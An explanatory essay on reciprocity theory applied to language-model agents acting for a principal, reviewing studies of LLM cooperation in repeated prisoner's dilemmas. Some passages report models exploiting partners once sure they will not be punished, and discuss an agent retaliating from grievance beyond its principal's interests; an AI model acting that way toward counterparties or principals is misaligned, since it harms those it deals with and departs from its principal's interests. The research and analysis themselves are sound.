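# Should language-model agents reciprocate favours and slights?

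## What reciprocity means for an agent that acts for someone else

Reciprocity means answering good treatment with good and bad treatment with bad. Biologists have used it to explain why unrelated animals help one another, and economists have used it to explain why people repay gifts and take revenge even when doing so leaves them worse off. Nearly all of that work concerns individuals acting for themselves. An LLM agent, by contrast, is a large language model that takes actions over several steps, such as sending offers or using tools, to carry out a task for somebody else. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, lists negotiating contracts, buying supplies and resolving disputes among the jobs people now give such agents.

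Suppose a small furniture maker uses an LLM agent to buy its hinges. In March the furniture maker paid an invoice nine days late, and the supplier waived the £200 late fee. In June the supplier tells the agent that the next shipment will arrive five days late, and asks it not to claim the £300 discount that the contract allows for late delivery. The furniture maker is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The supplier is the counterparty, which the agent deals with but does not represent. A third party is anyone else the dealing affects, such as a café waiting for its cupboards or a rival supplier that delivers on time and would like the order.

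Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. The agent would practise it by letting the £300 go because the supplier let the £200 go. But the definition does not fit the agent neatly, because the supplier did its favour for the furniture maker, who will also pay for any favour in return. The agent has nothing of its own at stake in the decision. It may not even know about the March waiver unless someone recorded it where the model can read it.

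Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they have treated others. The agent would practise this if it gave up the discount because the supplier is known to be patient with small customers in general. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Sobel (2005) points out in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* that other writers use "indirect" differently, for a favour that comes back from somebody other than the person who received it.

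Both kinds can be positive, returning good for good, or negative, returning harm for harm. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, found both forms in the Edda, a thirteenth-century collection of Norse verse that advises people to meet "smiles with smiles and lies with treachery".

### What reciprocity is easily confused with

The furniture maker pays for hinges and the supplier sends them under a contract. Each side owes its part whatever it thinks of the other, and a court can enforce both obligations. Reciprocity covers what the contract leaves open. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026), which models reciprocity for both firms and software agents, describes it as what keeps cooperation going where no contract binds the parties and no outsider enforces anything. The March waiver was this kind of act, because the supplier had a right to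 the fee and gave it up.

Altruism is unconditional kindness. An altruistic agent would forgo the £300 even for a supplier that had collected its late fee in full. Spite is a readiness to harm the other side whatever it has done.

Gratitude and resentment often move people to reciprocate. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, argued that gratitude, trust, suspicion and what he called moralistic aggression evolved to regulate the exchange of favours and keep cheats in check. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents the whole emotional state as a single number, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment. The definitions of reciprocity for an LLM agent concern only conduct, so an agent can return a favour whether or not it has anything like gratitude.

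Self-protection can look like negative reciprocity from the outside. Suppose a supplier has twice sent short shipments. An agent that starts counting the boxes before paying is protecting its principal. If it instead withholds an undisputed payment to make the supplier suffer, it is retaliating, which means making someone worse off because of what they did, beyond what self-protection requires.

Fairness concerns how people ought to divide benefits, and it applies even between strangers with no history. But it is also the standard by which people judge kindness. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine another person dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). An offer of 5 francs scored +29.4 on average and an offer of 4 scored −23.2, so the border between kind and unkind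 lay close to the equal split.

The students also cared about what else the other person could have done. They rated an offer of 2 francs at −71.9 when the other person could have offered anything from 0 to 10, −31.5 when 2 was the only possible offer, and −9.1 when the only alternatives were worse. Their rating of an offer of 8 also fell, from +62.0 to +41.1, when the giver had no choice. Falk and Fischbacher therefore define the kindness of an act as the advantage or disadvantage it gives the recipient over the giver, multiplied by an intention factor between zero and one that is highest when the giver had a real choice.

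Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, takes a stricter view and gives no credit for a forced favour, since "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must." In the hinge example, if the supplier's billing software waives every customer's first late fee, Rabin would say the furniture maker received no kindness in March, while the Zurich students would probably still have given the supplier a little credit. A questionnaire about imaginary francs is weak evidence on its own, but Falk and Fischbacher also cite an experiment with real choices. People in that experiment reciprocated much more weakly when chance had determined the first player's move, though most still reciprocated somewhat.

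### Evidence, incentive and debt

There are three quite different reasons why something that happened in March could matter to what the agent should do in June, and in ordinary talk people don't distinguish them.

The waiver may be evidence of how the supplier will behave. A supplier that forgave one late payment is somewhat more likely to be flexible next time, and perhaps more likely to be sincere when it promises a delay of only five days. On this view, the agent treats the waiver like a credit rating. It uses the waiver to adjust its forecast of the supplier's behaviour, then does whatever best serves the furniture maker.

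The agent's answer may also act as an incentive. If the agent gives up the discount, the supplier learns that flexibility is rewarded and has a reason to be flexible again, but if the agent claims the full £300, the supplier may well collect the next late fee. As an incentive, the answer matters only for its effect on later dealings.

The waiver may instead have left a debt, as an injury leaves a grievance. In that case, the agent should return the favour because the furniture maker owes one, and that reason ends once the two sides are even. People readily feel such debts, even for favours they never asked for. Fehr and Gächter describe shoppers who take a free sample from a smiling attendant and then buy a product they do not much like.

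With many orders to come and the same people on both sides, all three considerations tend to favour saying yes in June, though £300 is a generous return on £200. They would no longer all do so if the furniture maker were about to close its cupboard line and this were its last order of hinges. The incentive would be gone, because there would be no later conduct to influence. The evidence would still help the agent judge whether five days will turn into ten, but it would give no reason to part with £300. The debt would remain, and would if anything be more pressing, since the furniture maker would have no other chance to repay it.

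Suppose that the orders will continue, but a new owner has bought the supplier and begun to charge every customer every fee. The March waiver is no longer good evidence of how the supplier will act, and the agent should expect strictness. A plain gift looks like a weak incentive, and the agent might do better to offer the discount in return for a written promise to waive the next late fee. Whether any debt survives depends on whether the furniture maker owed it to the firm or to the people who have left, a question that does not arise for the other two reasons.

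Harm works the same way. An overcharge is evidence that the agent should check invoices. Moving an order elsewhere might deter the next overcharge. A grievance is a reason to retaliate even against a supplier that the furniture maker will never use again. Evidence and incentives matter because of the furniture maker's interests, but debts and grievances don't depend on those interests, so they are harder to reconcile with an agent's duties to its principal.

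### Strategic and intrinsic reciprocity

An agent practises strategic reciprocity if it returns favours and slights only because it expects to benefit later, so it stops when no future benefit is possible. An agent practises intrinsic reciprocity if it returns them for their own sake, even when it has nothing to gain. Sobel calls the strategic kind "instrumental", and some economists call it "weak" and the intrinsic kind "strong". Falk and Fischbacher, like Fehr and Gächter, use "reciprocity" alone to mean the intrinsic kind, and distinguish it from Trivers's reciprocal altruism, in which an individual returns favours only where future rewards follow. So one author may write that reciprocity is a form of self-interest and another that it refutes self-interest, without the two disagreeing about any fact.

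A single act seldom reveals whether the reciprocity behind it is strategic or intrinsic. Sobel imagines Paul, an executive who loses his job after more than ten years at a company when business turns bad. Paul destroys vital documents on his last day and keeps sabotaging computer files until he is caught six months later. If Paul acts strategically, he must expect some return, such as a reputation among future employers as someone not to push around. He then has a reason to let people know what he did, and an older Paul, with less career ahead of him, should be less inclined to do it. If his motive is intrinsic, what he does depends on whether his boss, Marsha, had any choice about firing him and how much goodwill she had built up beforehand, not on his age.

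The remedy also depends on whether Paul is strategic or intrinsic. If he is strategic, Marsha should change what he stands to gain or lose after he leaves, but if he is intrinsic, she should have treated him better while he was there. The hinge supplier is in Marsha's position towards the purchasing agent, so it needs the prospect of further orders if the agent is strategic and a record of past kindness if the agent is intrinsic.

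Experimenters can test whether people reciprocate only for future gain by having them play with partners they won't meet again. Fehr and Gächter gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. Members could then reduce one another's earnings, paying one token for every three taken away. In one version, the same four people played together for ten rounds. In the other, no two people met twice, so punishing a free rider could bring the punisher no benefit. Players punished free riders almost as heavily in the second version as in the first.

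Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a different result for generosity. In their game, the same players met repeatedly with no fixed end and could accept a loss for the other's benefit. These sacrifices mostly fitted selfish, forward-looking calculation, although past kindness also had a subtler effect. The two findings are compatible. Cabral and colleagues' players could expect to meet again, and strategic motives may explain most reciprocity under that condition. They also studied favours, whereas Fehr and Gächter studied punishment and report an emerging consensus that people punish harm more readily than they reward kindness.

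### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model for all this is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. In the version that researchers most often use, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points (the player's own payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
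| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

Rabin used the game to show why reciprocity is not a mild form of altruism. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 2 points and gives the partner 3, while cooperating with a defector costs only 1 and gives the partner 4. An altruist who thinks the first sacrifice is worth making should be even more willing to make the second. A player who cooperates only with cooperators must care about how the partner behaves.

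Rabin wrote this care into a formula:

utility = own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

A player's kindness is positive if they give the other player more than an even share of what was possible, and negative if they give less. Players gain utility by returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. If the stakes are small enough, two such players can both cooperate even in a single round. They can also both defect, if each expects the other to.

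Players without such preferences need repeated play to have a reason to reciprocate. In the repeated game, each player can base a choice on what has happened so far. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects ever after. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a computer tournament of the repeated game, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. He and the biologist William Hamilton applied the analysis to evolution in 1981 (Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*). In his 1984 book of the same name, Axelrod examined when such a strategy, once established, can resist invasion by a less cooperative one. Looking back in *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) gave the condition as a long enough "shadow of the future".

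How long is long enough? Suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another, and that the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A player who defects at once gets 5 in this round. The partner then defects for good, the best reply to that is to defect as well, and so every later round brings 1:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p).

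Cooperation does at least as well when 3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p). Multiplying through by (1 − p) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and so

p ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is how much the defector's payoff falls between that round and each later one. At p = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 14, while at p = 0.2 cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25. Waiting to defect later does not help, because a player faces the same comparison in every round.

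Tit-for-tat takes a defector back, and even this small amount of forgiveness means that future rounds must be more likely for cooperation to hold than under a strategy that never forgives. A player can exploit tit-for-tat by alternating, defecting for 5 and then cooperating for 0 while the partner retaliates. This earns 5 / (1 − p²), which beats steady cooperation whenever p is below 2/3. How much an agent should forgive is a separate question.

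For the purchasing agent, p is the chance that the furniture maker and the supplier will do business again. The formula assumes that this chance stays constant, that each side sees clearly what the other did, and that a point next year is worth as much as a point today. Real orders meet none of these assumptions exactly. The first fails worst when both sides know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, a self-interested player defects because the other side has no later round in which to punish or reward it. Both players can foresee this, so they defect in round nine too, since good conduct then won't change what happens in round ten. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

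People do not behave quite like that. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20 per cent, and found that language models playing ten-round games ranged from none to more than half. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is self-interested and will reason the same way. If the players have doubts about each other, cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a game of known length. The mere possibility that a purchasing agent is an intrinsic reciprocator therefore makes it worth treating well until near the end.

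### The trust game and the ultimatum game

In the prisoner's dilemma both sides move at once. Two other games give the second player a kindness or an unkindness to respond to.

In the trust game, the first player receives a sum of money and chooses how much of it to send to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player then chooses how much to return.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a fixed sum with another. If the other player accepts, both take their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing.

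The trust game tests positive reciprocity and the ultimatum game tests negative reciprocity when strangers play them once. A purely self-interested second player would return nothing in the trust game and accept a penny in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Gächter report that second players in the trust game often send money back, and tend to send more when they have received more, which unconditional altruism would not explain. They also report that second players in the ultimatum game are very likely to refuse offers below 30 per cent of the sum. Across several studies of one-off games, between 40 and 66 per cent of people made reciprocal choices, and between 20 and 30 per cent behaved quite selfishly.

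Sources disagree about whether people respond differently to unfair offers when more money is at stake. Rabin thought that most people would turn down ten cents out of a dollar, but that the vast majority would accept one million dollars out of ten million. His formula implies this because it caps kindness but not money. Fehr and Gächter cite an ultimatum experiment in which stakes equal to three months of the players' income made little or no difference. Rabin's ten-million example was an intuition that no experimenter could afford to test, but at the stakes tested so far, the evidence favours Fehr and Gächter.

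## How language models respond to cooperation and defection in repeated games

A furniture maker that uses a language model to buy hinges also takes on whatever habits of reciprocity the model has. Researchers have measured those habits mainly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they give the model a written description of the payoffs and a list of all earlier moves, which is its only information about its partner, and ask for its next move.

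### Early results

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order or names of the options, or replacing the points with dollars or coins, made no difference.

To test whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner wanted to cooperate, Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earns the most against a partner that will cooperate regardless. When they instead added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 switched from something like grim trigger to something like tit-for-tat, and resumed cooperating in round three, the same round in which tit-for-tat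 would have.

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested models against partners that cooperated at random, at rates the researchers varied from low to high. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and seldom retaliated when the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 exploited any partner that did not always cooperate. In the study's 2024 preprint, all three models rarely defected first. Because the partners did not respond to the models' moves, neither retaliation nor forgiveness could change their behaviour. A player who knew this would earn the most by always defecting, and by that standard Llama 3 played best.

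### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players pay into a common fund, and three other group dilemmas, such as splitting a restaurant bill equally when everyone can order the expensive dish. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters, listed every earlier round and gave the total number of rounds, usually ten.

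Across the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas that they play only once. The models differed much less in games where players only need to coordinate, succeeding 62 to 85 per cent of the time, so the models that rarely cooperated were not poor players in general.

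Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and how often it did so after its partner had defected. These are the figures for ten of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
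| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | Strict reciprocator |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | Unconditional defector |
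| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |

Affonso describes four main types. Strict reciprocators cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. Grudge-holders also cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, but less than 3 per cent after defection. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate, whatever the partner does. The only anti-reciprocator, LLaMA 3.3 70B, cooperates more after defection than after cooperation. The models that fit none of these types are moderate or weak reciprocators. Overall, 24 of the 25 models cooperated at least slightly more often after cooperation than after defection.

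The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less firm than the labels make it seem. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5 per cent of defections, which meets the cut-off for a grudge-holder, but it is labelled a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 5 of 181 defections (2.8 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179 (4.5 per cent), a difference of three moves.

Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger and the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat, but the definition of a grudge-holder also fits tit-for-tat. A player that followed tit-for-tat perfectly would cooperate 100% of the time after its partner cooperated and 0% of the time after its partner defected, and Affonso's cut-offs would class it as a grudge-holder. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ in what they do once a defector has gone back to cooperating, which the cooperation rate after a defection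 does not measure. Akata and colleagues did measure it, by using a partner that defected once and then cooperated.

### Unequal opponents and changing generations

The overall rates are not directly comparable because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models, which are their developers' more capable ones, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each. Many of those strategies never defect first, whereas the group of sixteen also played GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperates. As a result, 72 per cent of the moves Claude Opus 4.6 responded to were cooperative, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

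This explains a good part of the gap between them. After the first round, when there is something to respond to, Opus cooperated in about 68 per cent of rounds and Haiku in about 37 per cent. Had Haiku kept its own conditional rates but met partners as cooperative as those Opus met, it would have cooperated in about

0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent

of rounds. Nearly half of the 31-point difference therefore comes from the partners. The calculation is rough, since a model's moves also affect how its partners behave, but it is a reason not to read Affonso's ranking as a league table of character.

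Comparisons among the smaller models are more reliable. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3. Neither trend appears in the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 and GPT-5.4 48.4. Google's rate fell from 56.2 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

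Defection rose from 49.7 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, nearly double, and cooperation fell to an eighth of its earlier rate. Affonso mistakenly says that a firm upgrading from one to the other would get an agent that defects 33 times more often, but the warning itself is sound. A purchasing agent that used to reciprocate a supplier's flexibility may stop doing so after a routine update, without anyone at the firm having decided that it should.

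### The last round

A player that reciprocates only strategically has no reason to cooperate in round ten if both players know it is the last. Gemini 3 Pro behaved this way, cooperating in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent between the same rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and in 41 in round ten. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also kept their cooperation rates above 56 per cent at the end, though Sonnet 4.5's rate dropped from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent. Affonso concludes that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for these models, something they pursue for its own sake, and points out that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round.

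A model that simply plays tit-for-tat and ignores how many rounds remain would explain the figures at least as well. At least seven of the thirteen fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma normally never defect first: always cooperate, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov, gradual and soft majority. A model playing tit-for-tat would still be cooperating with all seven in round ten. That gives a cooperation rate of 54 per cent, and any cooperation with the other six would raise it. Affonso's 57 per cent also covers the other cooperation games, so the match is only approximate, but a model could reach a similar figure without any preference for cooperation.

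These models also cannot value cooperation unconditionally, since Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated with a partner that had just defected. The remaining explanations are intrinsic reciprocity and a habit of copying the partner regardless of how many rounds are left. Affonso grants that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. A sharper test would be to vary the length of the game, or the chance of another round, and check whether the models behave differently. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), language models cooperate at high rates and mostly play strategies such as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, but their cooperation barely changes with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. That finding favours habit, although it clearly does not describe Gemini 3 Pro.

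The distinction matters most to the hinge supplier when the furniture maker is about to place its final order. A model like Gemini 3 Pro would treat the supplier well until then. Whether a model like Opus 4.6 would continue to do so depends on whether it had noticed that the order was the last. If it was merely copying, someone might change its behaviour just by pointing out that the order was the last.

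### Does the model respond to its partner or repeat itself?

A player that cooperates after its partner has cooperated may just be repeating its own last move. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separate such repetition from responses to the partner. They start from the probability that a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The player's own last move is written first and its partner's second, so p(CD) is the probability that the player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected.

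Reciprocity is how much the partner's last move matters, averaged over both of the player's own moves:

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC)] − ½ [p(CD) + p(DD)]

Persistence is how much the player's own last move matters, averaged over both of the partner's:

persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD)] − ½ [p(DC) + p(DD)]

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. A player that always repeats its own last move has the reverse.

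Researchers have often used a shortcut, comparing only the rounds in which the two players made different moves. If a player cooperates more readily after being exploited than after exploiting its partner, so that p(CD) is greater than p(DC), the shortcut marks it as the opposite of a reciprocator. But both moves differ between those two situations, so the comparison mixes the two effects. Subtracting the first formula from the second makes p(CC) and p(DD) cancel, and leaves

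persistence − reciprocity = p(CD) − p(DC).

A player with p(CC) = 0.9, p(CD) = 0.6, p(DC) = 0.4 and p(DD) = 0.1 has a reciprocity of ½ (1.3) − ½ (0.7) = 0.3 and a persistence of ½ (1.5) − ½ (0.5) = 0.5. The shortcut gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is persistence minus reciprocity. Someone using it would conclude that this player rewards defection, although the player is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner has cooperated than after it has defected.

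Han and colleagues applied the full calculation to 200,000 decisions by five models, each playing ten-round games against a copy of itself:

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 |

All five models were more persistent than reciprocal, though Claude only narrowly. Qwen's reciprocity was negative, meaning that it cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. A sixth model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that Han and colleagues report separately, did the same.

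Some of this persistence may come from the design of the experiment. Each agent's prompt contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the calculation pools the two groups. Qwen took these instructions backwards, cooperating 7 per cent of the time when told to be cooperative and 80 per cent of the time when told to be selfish. Imagine agents that simply cooperate at those two rates and remember nothing. An agent that has just cooperated is then probably one of the 80-per-cent group, so the chance that it will cooperate next is

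(0.80² + 0.07²) / (0.80 + 0.07) ≈ 0.74.

For an agent that has just defected, the same reasoning gives about 0.20. The pooled data would therefore show a persistence of 0.54 even if no agent considered its own last move, and Qwen's measured figure is 0.749. The instructions made much less difference to Claude, but the effect is still 0.04 to 0.05, about the size of the gap between its two scores. It would be fairer to say that these models kept to a course of action than that they copied their own last moves. Either way, the partner's conduct influenced them less than a reader would guess from the usual cooperation rates.

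### What persistence does to Affonso's figures

Affonso measures reciprocity as a player's cooperation rate after its partner cooperates minus its cooperation rate after its partner defects. This measure doesn't hold the player's own last move constant, so it can partly reflect a tendency to repeat that move.

Consider a player that repeats its own last move 90 per cent of the time and ignores its partner completely. Let it play against tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat cooperated in the last round, the player must have cooperated in the round before that. The player therefore cooperated in the last round with probability 0.9, and it will cooperate now with probability

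0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The hypothetical player has a 0.18 probability of cooperating if tit-for-tat defected in the last round. It would score 64 points on Affonso's index, although its true reciprocity is zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 63 points on Affonso's index and 24 on Han and colleagues' measure. The two experiments also used different prompts and opponents, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

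Persistence cannot explain the results for Claude Opus 4.6. It opened with cooperation in all 72 of its games, but had switched to defection by the second round in 21 of them. A persistent player would have kept cooperating. Among Affonso's frontier models, those that opened by cooperating and then almost never cooperated after a defection were responding to their partners. The smaller models played many games against partners that were also responding to them, so there could be a lot of persistence that the index doesn't show. Only a new calculation from the round-by-round data could settle this.

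### Payoff size, language and wording

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game unchanged. The condition for cooperation under grim trigger, for instance, was p ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 1/2. With payoffs in hundredths of a point, it becomes (500 − 300) / (500 − 100), which is still 1/2. Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and every model's behaviour changed. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of rounds at the least cooperative scale and 91 per cent at the most cooperative, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37 to 45 per cent. Cooperation often rose in some models while it fell in others, so the average over all five hid much of the effect.

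Human players also react to stakes, but usually modestly, and mainly when the sums are large compared with their income. The models' behaviour changed most among the smallest numbers, where a one-unit difference would not matter to a person. An agent might therefore treat a supplier differently depending on whether the contract states prices in pence or pounds, though nobody has tested that in a real purchase.

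The language of the prompt also affected cooperation. With the payoffs at their original size, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English and 55 per cent in French. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but asked the model to maximise its reward, so differences involving those two languages may reflect this contradictory wording rather than the language.

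Instructions about character did not work reliably. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, while Qwen and Grok still did the reverse. Han and colleagues suspect that the cover story, a criminal interrogation, caused this because "cooperative" could mean helping the police. If so, the models may have understood the word but applied it to the wrong party. A purchasing agent told to "be cooperative" could similarly take that to mean cooperating with the furniture maker or with the supplier.

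Other work suggests that instructions can strongly affect how much a model cooperates when the model takes them as intended. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for the game after being told to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 0.6 per cent of the time, while its cooperative ones cooperated with each other in every round. But the instruction to be aggressive had different effects on different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 41 per cent of the time with each other and 63 per cent of the time with cooperative ones. Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other but cooperated about 30 per cent of the time with cooperative ones.

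The story around a game has influenced how models play since the early ones. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) presented identical payoffs as different situations, and both GPT-4 and its predecessor cooperated more in a story about friends sharing something than in most of the others. Affonso used bare payoffs, and planned tests with cover stories and assigned personalities but did not run them at scale. The 71.5 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore describes the model under one kind of prompt, and does not show how it would respond to, for example, a supplier's apologetic email.

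### Partners that never retaliate

Pairing a player with a partner that always cooperates is a good way to tell reciprocity from self-interest, because a reciprocator will cooperate in return, while a self-interested player will take advantage of the partner once it is sure it won't be punished. GPT-4 took advantage when Akata and colleagues described such a partner to it, but Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated throughout with such a partner.

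*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) shows how a decision to exploit can form. The experimenters had a model play the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies, and the model could see the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its written reasoning, they estimated how strongly it believed it was facing a given strategy and how likely it was to defect. In round 14 of a game against an unconditional cooperator, the estimated belief settled on the correct strategy, and the probability of defecting then rose sharply. The model was using its partner's cooperation only as evidence, to predict whether it could defect without being punished. This single game does not establish how common the pattern is.

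In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play against 240 established strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as tit-for-tat, usually opened with cooperation, and retaliated against some defections while letting others pass. They also report that the models built up more and more wins as the games went on. Tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of its partner, so if the wins are real, the models must have been exploiting some of their opponents.

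There is reason to doubt the study, though, because it compares the models with only ten people, and it describes the models in one place as slower than people to adapt to a change in the partner's strategy and in another as faster. Some of the reported payoffs are also impossible. For example, Singh and colleagues report an average of 4.25 points for a player that cooperates in 81.4 per cent of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that player can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points, even if its partner always cooperates.

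### Playing against a copy

Two firms may well use the same model, in which case the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent are likely to reason alike. If they always make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, they either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that knows this has a strong reason to cooperate, even in a single round.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found signs of such reasoning in seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a matching copy of themselves. Their cooperation depended on the expected similarity in behaviour, not on whether the other player was the same model.

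In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Anthropic does not give figures, name the models or say when they defected. Each agent may have worked out the best moment to defect just before the others did and, because they were alike, they all picked the same one. Two tit-for-tat players who both defect will keep defecting forever, because each copies the other's last move.

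Games between copies of the same model also make reciprocity harder to measure. If both copies tend to start defecting around round eight, one will often defect just after the other, which looks like retaliation even if neither was responding to the other. Every game in Han and colleagues' study was between copies. Affonso's fixed strategies avoid this problem, but they don't reproduce the surprise, temptation or confusion that might affect how a real counterparty plays.

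### Changing partners and reputation

Direct reciprocity needs partners who meet again. People cooperate 56.1 per cent of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for 100 rounds, and 28.5 per cent of the time when the experimenter keeps shuffling the partners. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, took these human results from an earlier experiment and looked for the same drop in five small open models, but mostly did not find it. With shuffled partners, Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 93 to 88 per cent, Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent, and Llama's also rose. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

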